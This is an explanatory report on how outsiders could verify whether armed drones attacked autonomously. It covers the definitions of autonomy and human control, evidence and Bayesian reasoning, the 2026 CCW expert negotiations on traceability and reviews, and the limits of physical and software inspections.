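# Can outsiders verify how autonomous a deployed AI system actually was?

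## Autonomy in weapons and what it means to verify it

An armed drone can attack because a person commands it to, or because its own computer has found a target. Suppose a drone dives on a truck and explodes. In one version, a soldier kilometres away watches the drone's video, picks out the truck and orders the attack over a radio link. The drone is then a remotely operated weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon for which a human commands every attack over a communication link. In the other version, the soldier has sent the drone into the area and turned to other work. The onboard computer finds the truck in the camera image, matches it with a stored description of a military vehicle and starts the dive. The drone is then an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator.

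Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomous and remotely operated weapons may look identical from outside, and that autonomy may be "just a setting" on an otherwise remotely controlled drone. To tell whether a drone that hit a truck was acting autonomously, an outsider would need to know whether an order reached it before the dive, whether the order meant that truck or any truck, and whether the person who gave the order had looked at the picture long enough to judge it. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a state that enriches uranium for weapons needs cascades of centrifuges, whereas autonomy resides mainly in software.

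### Functions, occasions and the loop

A weapon is autonomous when its critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and engaging a target, are automated. Identifying means recognising that a shape in the sensor data is a kind of thing the weapon may attack. Selecting means settling on one such thing, and engaging means applying force to it. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have used the same three verbs to characterize these weapons, and they adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The CCW is the UN treaty under which states discuss the subject by consensus.

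A drone's computer may hold the aircraft level, steer around trees and find the way home without touching any critical function. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the engineering reason, which is that a military machine is a set of subsystems, including sensors, communications, navigation, targeting and firing, and each often runs its own algorithms, some of them AI and some conventional. A drone can therefore navigate by itself but wait for a human before it fires, or a pilot can fly it to the battlefield and let its computer take over the targeting there. The same drone can operate either way on different flights, so a description of it as autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies the function and the flight.

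Military writers describe a human's role in an attack as in, on, or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. The computer may draw a box around the truck, but the drone circles until somebody presses a button. A human on the loop can only supervise and stop the attack, so the drone dives unless somebody intervenes. When the human is out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after the weapon is activated. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, because its computer can carry out all three critical functions without any action from the supervisor.

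### The four claims

People who argue about whether a drone "was autonomous" are often arguing about different claims. Capability is the claim that the system could attack autonomously because it had the necessary sensors, processor and software on board. Configuration is the claim that somebody had switched that mode on. Use is the claim that the system attacked autonomously on this occasion. Quality of control is the claim that the human approval, where there was any, was a real decision.

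Each of these can be true while the next is false. A drone may have an autonomous mode that its crew never turns on. The mode may be on, but a soldier spots the truck before the computer does and orders the dive by hand. An autonomous attack may have a supervisor who could have stopped it but was watching six screens and had two seconds to react, so failing to object was not a decision to allow it.

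Capability, configuration and use are nested, so proof of use also proves configuration and capability, and proof that a drone lacked the capability rules out the other two. Evidence about configuration alone doesn't establish use. Quality of control is separate, because it can fail even when no autonomous attack took place. For example, a soldier who approves every target the computer proposes, taking a second for each and not looking, exercises poor control but still leaves a complete record of human commands.

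UN investigators reported in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers during the war in Libya. Ismael Demir, the Turkish president of defence industries, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but, as Kallenborn recounts, acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. Demir came close to conceding the capability but disputed the use, so even a thorough inspection of the Kargu-2's software could not have settled the disagreement.

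### Five test cases

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the environment triggers them, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the strike. This suggests asking, in doubtful cases, whether a person had already chosen what the weapon struck.

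If an operator chooses a truck and commands a drone to attack it with the autonomous mode switched off, the drone is capable of autonomy but was neither configured nor used that way. Anyone who examines the drone in a hangar will find the targeting software and may report an autonomous weapon. That is correct about what the drone can do, but it doesn't show how any attack was carried out. An inspector can also make the opposite mistake, because seeing the mode off on Monday is little evidence about Tuesday if a few keystrokes can change it.

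Terminal guidance is onboard steering in the last part of a flight towards a target that a human has already chosen. For example, a soldier marks a truck on the screen, the radio link drops out, and the computer keeps the truck in the centre of the image until impact. The attack does not count as autonomous, because a human identified and selected the target. From outside, however, it looks more like an autonomous attack than any other non-autonomous attack does, because the drone carries machine vision, perhaps with a specialised AI chip, and receives no commands in its last seconds. The classification holds only while the computer follows the same truck. If the tracker loses the truck behind a wall and locks onto another vehicle, the computer has selected a target that no person chose, and the operator may not know it.

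A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area, then dives on a target and destroys itself. It can be launched with only a class of target specified, such as air-defence radars or tanks. The CCW experts rejected the argument that choosing the class amounts to choosing the target. Their draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), provided that a weapon is not excluded from being characterized as autonomous because a human operator set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained during the 2026 session that specifying a class of targets does not exclude a system either, if the system itself determines which objects within that class to attack. A loitering munition launched this way is autonomous in capability, configuration and use.

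The same case raises the question of when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins at activation, because from then on anyone in the weapon's area of operation who fits its target profile (the stored technical description of what it may strike) is in danger, detected or not. On their view, the decision that matters for assessing the quality of control is the launch, perhaps hours before the explosion. The evidence then has to show what the person who launched the munition knew about the area and how long that knowledge would stay accurate.

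A drone following a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates may fly for hundreds of kilometres with no radio link and no human attention, but it is not autonomous in the sense that matters here, because a person chose the location. The computer does not identify or select a target, so if the truck it was sent to hit has driven off, the drone strikes the empty spot. Kallenborn calls this navigational autonomy and notes that it has not much concerned arms controllers. It does make physical evidence harder to interpret. Kallenborn suggests that a recovered drone without any means of receiving remote commands would be strong evidence of autonomous operation, but a drone built only to follow satellite coordinates might lack a command receiver too. The missing receiver becomes strong evidence once the investigator also shows that the drone had a sensor and software able to pick out a target.

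In the last case, a commander releases a swarm of a hundred drones with one press of a button. Whether the drones were used autonomously depends on what the commander approved. If the approval covered a list of a hundred vehicles, one for each drone, a person chose every target. If it covered an area and a class of target, and the drones divided the work among themselves, no individual attack had a human in the loop, even though a person approved the swarm's release. Even with the list, the quality of control is doubtful, because a hundred targets approved at once may have had less scrutiny than a single target would. An observer can't work out which kind of approval was given from the number of drones alone. Kallenborn reasons that people are unlikely to be able to steer hundreds of drones at once, but that pre-programmed routes can produce a similar effect. A better sign that the computers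 are choosing is that the drones change their behaviour when something unexpected happens.

### Verification and its two errors

In *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. The judge does not simply take a party's word. (In software engineering, "verification" means checking that a program behaves as expected.) A verification system detects and deters violations, and it also lets a compliant state show that it complies, which is useful to an army that does keep a human in command of every strike. UNIDIR also warns that a violator may submit to verification in order to appear compliant. An obvious way to try this would be to present a fleet for inspection with its autonomous modes off.

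Monitoring is the part of verification that collects information. Judging compliance comes afterwards and requires different skills. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010), a report for the US Congress, distinguishes between collecting data, analyzing it, evaluating whether the other country has kept the treaty, and resolving any dispute. Woolf describes the evaluation as essentially political, since the treaty's wording may be unclear and some uncertainty in the data will remain.

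The best-known illustration is a large early-warning radar that the United States detected under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the early 1980s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the periphery of a country, facing outward. Monitoring established where the radar was, but the Soviet Union replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a reading of "periphery" that would have covered the site. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that no independent body existed to rule on the matter, and that under these treaties each state judged the other's compliance for itself. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

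A recording of a drone strike that shows no radio commands in the last ten seconds is monitoring data. Whether it points to a breach depends on which of the four claims the rule concerns. A ban on possessing autonomous weapons concerns capability, a ban on attacking people with them concerns use, and a duty to exercise human judgement concerns the quality of control. Kallenborn wants arms control to shift its focus from the production and acquisition of weapons to their use in combat, during or after the attack. This is sensible because autonomous and remotely controlled drones share so much hardware, but it gives up most of the chance of catching a violation before anyone is hurt.

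A verifier can raise a false alarm by accusing a party that complied, or can miss a violation, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, observes that a government could detect every violation by always accusing, but the treaty would collapse. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) specifies both. When its inspectors test whether nuclear material is missing, they generally set the probability of a false alarm at a small value such as 1 per cent and plan their samples for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. They can do this because they measure quantities of material with instruments whose errors they know.

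Evidence about who commanded a drone comes in degrees, and O'Neill gives the rule for weighing such evidence, which is Bayes' theorem:

P1 = (P2 × P4) / (P2 × P4 + P3 × (1 − P4))

P1 is the probability that the other side violated the rule, given the evidence. P2 is the probability of seeing this evidence if it did, P3 is the probability of seeing it if it did not, and P4 is the probability the observer gave to a violation before seeing the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radio falls silent before impact in 90 per cent of autonomous attacks and, because of terminal guidance, in 30 per cent of human-commanded ones. Two analysts can then reason correctly from the same recording of a silence and still disagree. One who thought autonomous use 10 per cent likely should now put it at 25 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent should now put it at 75 per cent.

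The decision to accuse also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false accusation does twice the harm of a missed violation, then under O'Neill's decision rule an analyst should accuse only when the probability of a violation is above two thirds, so the suspicious analyst would accuse and the trusting one would not. Better monitoring does not always end such disagreements. O'Neill shows that it can even leave an observer less sure about a piece of incriminating evidence, because a state that knows it is closely watched is less likely to have cheated.

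### How much verification is enough

Arms control has never required perfect detection. Paul Nitze, the American negotiator and adviser who defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, set out a more modest standard in a speech that December (a copy is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). He said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States must be able to detect the violation in time to respond. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile, but argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without being detected, and that without testing, training and bases the missiles would not be a significant force.

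That argument applies poorly to software. An army could train its crews on remotely controlled drones and load the autonomous targeting program shortly before an offensive, so satellites would have little to photograph. Kallenborn's partial answer is that any autonomous weapon has to fit into a military's doctrine, organisation and training, which leave traces in public documents and intercepted communications, at least where the state is open or careless. A handful of secret autonomous strikes would also rarely give an army the kind of advantage Nitze had in mind, and an army that used such drones by the thousand would lose many of them on enemy ground, where the other side could take them apart. The standard therefore looks achievable on military significance but much harder to meet on timing, because the best evidence arrives after the attacks have begun.

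Officials in the Reagan administration thought verification should detect more than militarily significant violations, because a state that breaks treaties at will does political harm even when it gains no military advantage. The Krasnoyarsk radar, whose military significance Podvig and Woolf call questionable, was one of these lesser violations, and Washington pursued it forcefully. A strike on a single truck at the edge of a village has even less military significance. But if the people in the truck were civilians, a court may have to establish who or what chose it as a target, and a finding about the army's general practice is not enough to establish that.

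### The outsiders and their access

Rival states have the most equipment. They watch one another with satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, which treaties call national technical means, and Woolf notes that they would do so even without a treaty. Their inspectors can enter the other country only if an agreement allows it. In wartime they also get the drones that come down on their own side of the front, which peacetime inspectors lack. They have a motive to accuse each other, and often a reason to keep their best evidence secret.

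A treaty body has whatever access its treaty grants, which may include declarations, inspections and on-site monitoring equipment. According to UNIDIR, states negotiate this access reciprocally, so each wants to look deeply into the others' affairs but must accept equal intrusion into its own. No such body exists for autonomous weapons. A United Nations transcript records that the CCW experts agreed in 2026 on elements of an instrument but did not settle what kind of instrument it should be.

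UN investigators, such as those who reported on Libya, have a mandate to examine a particular conflict or set of sanctions. They interview witnesses, study photographs and debris, and write to governments, which may decline to answer. Journalists and private research groups work with much the same material but have no mandate. The organisation Conflict Armament Research, for example, identifies the components of recovered drones and traces them to their origins. Neither journalists nor these groups have any right to see the operator's flight records.

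Courts come closest to being able to compel disclosure. A national court can often order a party to hand over documents, though governments resist on grounds of state secrecy. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, may call for documents but can only take formal note of a refusal. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court drew no adverse conclusion. In the same judgment, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence to prove its case against Albania, because Albania alone controlled the waters where direct proof would have been found.

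## What governments have agreed about autonomous weapons, and what they will not disclose

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 states parties. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts (GGE) to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something weaker. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reproduces the mandate. It was published by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

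In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch recounts that the experts he chaired met for 30 days over three years and worked from his draft. They officially adopted their report on Friday 4 September 2026, but he had stopped the clock that evening so that the talks could continue, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the Saturday. Because the group worked by consensus, a single delegation could block any sentence, and delegations fought over some of the sentences most useful to an outside investigator.

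### A definition by capability

Paragraph 25 of the report, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The set must be able to perform all three critical functions, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Hours before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings the group had worked from. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered asking what a system was designed for or what its primary function was, but adopted neither test. A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone outside the characterization by selling it as remotely controlled, with an optional autonomous mode. A drone that hits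 an empty truck and kills nobody is still covered if it could have killed. A drone with targeting software on board is also covered, even while its autonomous mode is off and a soldier commands every dive.

One sentence of the paragraph complicates this by referring to a "specific group of targets". When delegations asked what the expression meant, the chair answered that it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. This implies that a weapon can fall outside the characterization if people have chosen the group of targets, but not if they have specified only a class of targets.

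Suppose an officer sees a column of six armoured vehicles in reconnaissance video and launches a loitering munition at it. The next day the officer launches an identical munition to attack any armoured vehicle in the same valley. The first launch is against a specific group and the second is against a class, but the two munitions may carry the same software. The launches differ in what the officer had determined beforehand, and the evidence of that is in the orders, the planning documents and the video. The chair insisted that only capability matters, but under this sentence the circumstances of the particular attack seem to matter again.

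In a working paper published before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. States have not bound themselves to it, however. The chair described paragraph 25 as a working characterization, and Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the paragraph to be descriptive and that it did not prejudge future understandings.

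### Weapons spread over a network

The phrase "operating together" was a late change. In December 2025 the expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally agreed on "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, explains that functional integration limited the characterization to components the weapon needed to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in a much looser arrangement than one designed as a unit.

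Sari gives the example of a network of sensors, computers and weapons in which one node captures the data, another validates the target and a third attacks, with these roles changing according to circumstances. The combination that counts as the autonomous weapon system is therefore not fixed, and it may not be possible to determine it in advance. Sari adds that, on a literal reading, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. A state might then have to review the legality of equipment it has never regarded as a weapon.

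The looser phrase, "operating together", can cover more weapons, but an investigator may find it harder to prove that it applies. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck, a computer at headquarters classifies it as a military vehicle and sends the coordinates to a cheap attack drone, and no human approves the target. Under this wording, the whole arrangement can qualify as an autonomous weapon even though the attack drone contains no targeting software. But the attack drone's wreckage could look just like that of a drone following a pre-programmed route to coordinates that a person had chosen, which is not an autonomous weapon. To tell them apart, the investigator would need the records of the headquarters computer and of the traffic between the machines, which never leave the operator's possession.

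### Rules on use, without a rule on possession

Most of the prohibitions that delegations debated in the last week concerned the use of autonomous weapons. They would bar states from directing these weapons at civilians and from using any that are inherently indiscriminate, cause superfluous injury, or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Further paragraphs called for human judgement and control.

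An earlier draft would also have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring the prohibited weapons. The chair removed that paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Türkiye had asked for the deletion the day before, arguing that the laws of war govern how states use weapons and that a ban on production would affect defence procurement and industrial policy. India had similar reservations and wanted room for research on countermeasures. Germany said it deeply regretted the deletion and considered the matter integral to future negotiations.

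The deletion matters for verification because a definition based on capability and a rule on use require different evidence. Capability lasts, so an inspector with access to a hangar could look for it in peacetime by examining sensors, processors and software. But without a rule against possession, an inspector who finds an autonomous mode has shown only that the drone fits the definition, which its owner may freely admit. A breach of the rules on use happens at a particular time, and proving it requires evidence of what orders were given and what effects the crew could foresee. Test reports might show whether those effects were foreseeable. The army that carried out the attack holds nearly all of this evidence.

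### The dispute over traceability

When the last session opened, the chair's text recommended, but did not require, that states ensure the functioning and effects of these weapons are predictable, explainable and traceable. To follow it, states would have needed such evidence.

Pakistan made the fullest case for traceability and explainability. According to a United Nations transcript of 2 September, its delegate argued that predictability lets a commander judge an attack beforehand, while traceability and explainability make it possible to investigate the attack afterwards and hold an individual accountable. Brazil, Ireland and the ICRC made similar arguments. Türkiye objected to strict language on individual accountability, saying it remained unsettled who bears criminal responsibility, and on what factual basis, when a system engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied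 that this difficulty was exactly why the text contained terms such as traceability.

India pointed out that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms of the law of war, and said it did not know what they would entail for weapon design. Russia complained that the concepts were unclear and that nobody knew how states would apply them in practice. The United Arab Emirates noted that they had no agreed technical or legal definition. The United States objected more generally that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, so any such measure should be tied to existing rules on attack. It proposed a replacement based on testing for reliability, which did not mention traceability.

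The complaint about definitions had some merit, because speakers used "traceability" to mean different things. Mexico, Peru and Spain supported the term that afternoon. Mexico connected it with accountability, while Peru and Spain treated it as a condition of complying with the law of war. According to a United Nations transcript, the British delegate said in the same meeting that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Since this is close to explainability, Britain suggested keeping only "explainability", though it did not object to "traceability" if the text tied the two together.

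A record that satisfied the British reading might show why a drone's computer classified a truck as a military vehicle, and which training images led it to do so, but it need not show whether a soldier approved the attack. To establish autonomous use, an outsider would want a timed log of commands and engagements. Utrecht University's delegation, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, came closest to proposing one. It observed that traceability was the concept least represented elsewhere in the text and suggested a new sentence under which states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them recount and review how the weapons had functioned. The state would keep these logs for its own use, and nobody else would gain a right to see them. The sentence would still have made a difference, because a court can ask a government for a log only if the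 government has kept one.

The revised draft of 3 September kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable"; Britain had suggested the reverse. The United States preferred to delete the whole sub-paragraph but was willing to keep working with the concepts. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set. Pakistan's delegate answered that he failed to see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability, according to a United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the sub-paragraph, and several of them offered to qualify its wording. With about a day left, the chair set the matter aside for further work.

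The following week he presented the adopted report to the committee preparing the CCW's review conference. He said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. He did not mention traceability or records, so it is uncertain whether the word "traceability" remained in the text after the last night of talks. Austria complained at the same meeting that the text had lost important paragraphs and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concludes that the report does not fully reflect the experts' progress.

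In open session, the United States asked for several deletions, including the sub-paragraph on traceability. Russia also asked for several, including the paragraph on national investigations. Both countries objected to a provision on reviewing modified weapons.

### Reviews and investigations by the state itself

The provision on modified weapons was part of a paragraph on legal reviews, in which a state's own lawyers examine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The draft extended them to modifications that affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. This is perhaps the most important part for software, because an update can give a remotely operated drone an autonomous mode without any change to its hardware. Russia considered the extension unnecessary.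 The United States proposed a narrower version, covering modifications that could make a weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful.

The draft also encouraged states to share how they conduct reviews. Sharing would be voluntary, and states could withhold national security information and commercial secrets. The United Arab Emirates said it attached great importance to both restrictions. Other governments might therefore learn how a state organises its reviews, but they would have no right to the findings on any particular drone.

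The draft of 2 September would have had states ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations and taking appropriate action. The chair specified that this provision covered only a state's own use of the weapons. Pakistan stressed the word "internal" and noted that the provision prescribed no forum, procedure or institution. Russia nevertheless called it interference in the internal affairs of states.

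The chair then shortened the paragraph to what he called its essence. On 3 September the British delegate noticed that the sentence seemed to lack an object now that investigation and reporting were gone, and suggested adding that the mechanisms were for addressing incidents. States still disagreed about the verb. The United States and Britain wanted "need to" instead of "must", and Russia wanted "are encouraged to".

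In both a legal review and an internal investigation, the state judges its own conduct, so neither amounts to verification. The chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions no inspections, declarations or outside body. Internal procedures may still help outsiders by producing documents that a court might later demand or an official might leak. A state that has investigated an incident also finds it harder to claim ignorance of it.

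### Source code, training data and American policy

In the last hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The delegate also said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. Türkiye asked the chair to put the statement on record, and he agreed. The United Nations transcript of the meeting shows no other delegation disputing it.

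The statement is one government's reading and does not bind the others, but it probably describes the report correctly, since none of the measures delegations debated involved handing over code. Türkiye also has an obvious interest in the point, because the Kargu-2, the drone at the centre of the dispute over Libya, is Turkish-made, and its software would be among the first things an investigator asked for. Code and training data would not settle a dispute over how a weapon was used, but without them an outsider would find it hard to confirm even that it had the capability the characterization depends on.

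The United States asks its own armed forces for something close to traceability. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, annotated the January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, if the possible consequences of an unintended engagement warrant it, designers must choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. Scharre marks this requirement as new. The same passage calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, which in principle make it harder to alter a weapon's software unnoticed.

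The American position in Geneva is consistent with the directive, since a government can consider audits good practice and still deny that the law of war requires them. But the relevant personnel belong to the department or work for it, and the directive gives outside investigators no access, even though a weapon built to this standard should contain much of the information they would need. This suggests that the obstacle in later talks is less how to build an audit trail than who may read it.

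### The review conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Many states wanted more. In September 2025 Brazil had declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters of that view. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues the experts had left open.

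Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and it wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all, and Britain asked for one with broad support. The United States had said during the September session that the draft was robust enough to advance the discussions, provided it stated existing law correctly.

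The Philippine delegate said states were divided between those that consider the existing law of war sufficient and those that want further guardrails. Ireland, which wants further guardrails, pointed out that the CCW's protocol on mines already contains technical design specifications that go well beyond the general law. This precedent matters for verification because states that agreed on how mines must be built could presumably also agree to require recorders on drones.

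Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the states at the conference found only minimal common ground and gave no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They had still not decided the legal form of any instrument, which the experts' mandate had left open in 2023.

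## Inspecting weapons and their software before use

States could agree to inspections in a later treaty. An inspector might then have to examine a parked drone and judge whether it could attack on its own.

### What an inspector can see

With the covers off, the inspector can examine the drone's weapon mounts, cameras, antennas and circuit boards, which mainly show what the drone is capable of. A drone with no warhead and nowhere to attach a weapon cannot attack, whether a computer or a remote pilot controls it. A computer needs a camera to recognise a truck, but so does a remote pilot. A radio receiver shows that a human could send the drone an order to attack, but not that the drone must wait for one.

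Processors are more informative. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors look for AI chips, which perform the many simple multiplications of a neural network in parallel. He cites a McKinsey forecast that a single type of specialised chip would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years, and infers that inspectors could identify most such systems by their chips. He concedes that ordinary processors can run the same algorithms more slowly, which may be enough for a small drone, so he regards a chip inspection as a first pass. An AI chip may also be used only for navigation or terminal guidance, and investigators who find processors in wreckage face the same ambiguity.

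The operator's console might provide evidence about the quality of control, though nothing on the drone does. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggest in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a treaty could set standards for the console, such as requiring the operator to take one unmistakable action to select a target when the screen shows several, and another to start the attack. If an inspector found that a single button approved a hundred targets, that would be some evidence of how carefully an operator could consider them. But inspecting the console's design would not show what an operator did in a particular attack.

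### The European model

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. For example, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks. *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines the categories by features an inspector can measure. A tracked battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn full circle. Inspectors were allowed only the access they needed to confirm the number and type of weapons by eye, and the host could cover sensitive equipment.

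The Vienna Document, a parallel agreement on military transparency, has a broader purpose. According to *Key documents*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), it provides for yearly exchanges of military information, advance notice and observation of major military activities, and inspections.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that inspections like these could verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, the fixtures under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons. A drone with any of these would breach the ban whatever its software, so inspectors would not have to determine who chose its targets. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

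Small drones would have been a problem even under a total ban. Soldiers can arm a commercial quadcopter with a grenade and a simple release clip, so the absence of hard points is weak evidence that a drone can't be used as a weapon. CFE inspectors also had no right to open a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres, and had to rely on the escorts' declaration of what was inside. That was acceptable for tanks, which are too big for such a container, but many loitering munitions would fit.

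The CFE negotiators had to deal with machines that looked alike but did different jobs. They counted every version of a combat aircraft as a combat aircraft, even one equipped only for reconnaissance. Some armoured vehicles looked like troop carriers but had no room for an infantry squad, so inspectors could ask the crew to open the hatches and let them look inside. The owners of certain Soviet-built training jets could remove up to 550 of them from the count by disarming them. They had to take out the weapon attachments, firing controls and aiming equipment, remove or cut the wiring, and supply before-and-after photographs of each component's location.

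States could adapt the rule for training jets by counting every armed drone with a camera and a capable processor as autonomous unless its owner had physically disabled the targeting equipment. This rule would fit the CCW experts' characterization of autonomous weapons by capability. It would also cover drones that attack only on a human's command and use their processors for terminal guidance. Armies would probably resist it for much the same reason they would resist a total ban on armed drones.

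The European agreements are now more useful as models than as working inspection arrangements. Altmann describes the CFE Treaty as defunct. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), Russia suspended Vienna Document inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and invaded Ukraine a month later. Graef (2025) reports that EU and NATO members now have a policy against military inspections in Russia and Belarus. States had failed to modernise the Vienna Document even before the invasion, and the German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for blocking the scheduled update since 2016.

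### The case against inspecting software

If a treaty permits remotely controlled drones and forbids only autonomous attack, inspectors have to examine the software. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021) that states had "no feasible technical manner" of showing one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. The commission reasoned that states would have to give foreign inspectors access to the weapon's code at short notice, and would refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems. It called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

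The commission also had other reasons for opposing a ban, and Altmann recalls that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control. But Gubrud and Altmann, who want a ban, had already concluded in 2013 that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option.

Their reasoning and the commission's combine into an argument with five premises. The same hardware can attack in either mode. The two modes may differ by only a single setting. The owner can replace the code after the inspector leaves. Nobody can show that a large program contains no hidden option. States would consider the necessary search too intrusive. Together they make a strong case against relying on inspection alone, but some premises are weaker than others, and some matter only under particular rules.

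### Shared hardware and the single setting

The premise about shared hardware holds for a large drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer, but not for the simplest drones. A cheap drone that only relays video to a pilot's goggles may have nothing on board that could recognise a truck. An inspector could rule out onboard targeting by examining its circuits, and states could in principle agree to keep certain drones permanently limited in this way, much as they agreed to cut the wiring of training jets.

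Such an agreement would be hard for armies to accept, because jamming gives them a strong reason to want terminal guidance, which requires an onboard processor. It would also be fairly easy to evade. A workshop could add a small computer after the inspection, and a drone with no targeting software can still take part in an autonomous attack if another computer in its network selects the target.

The premise that autonomy can depend on a software setting comes from how armies already build weapons. Under the US definition that Gubrud and Altmann discuss, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and control the engagement once a human gives the signal. Removing the need for that signal could be as simple as changing a software setting.

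Whether a weapon is switched to autonomous mode matters only if the rule restricts how the weapon is used. If the rule restricts what the weapon can do, an inspector needs to establish only that the mode exists, and the manufacturer may even publicise it. NSCAI notes that the Chinese company Ziyan advertises its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out autonomous lethal strikes, although sales material can exaggerate.

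### Replacing the code

Altmann points out that a state could let inspectors examine the control program, then upload a modified version soon after they found nothing wrong. It could also swap the program before the inspection. After CFE inspectors named the site they wanted to see, the host had up to six hours to prepare for their arrival. It is difficult to hide a battalion of tanks in that time, but a technician could load a different program onto a drone without leaving any visible trace.

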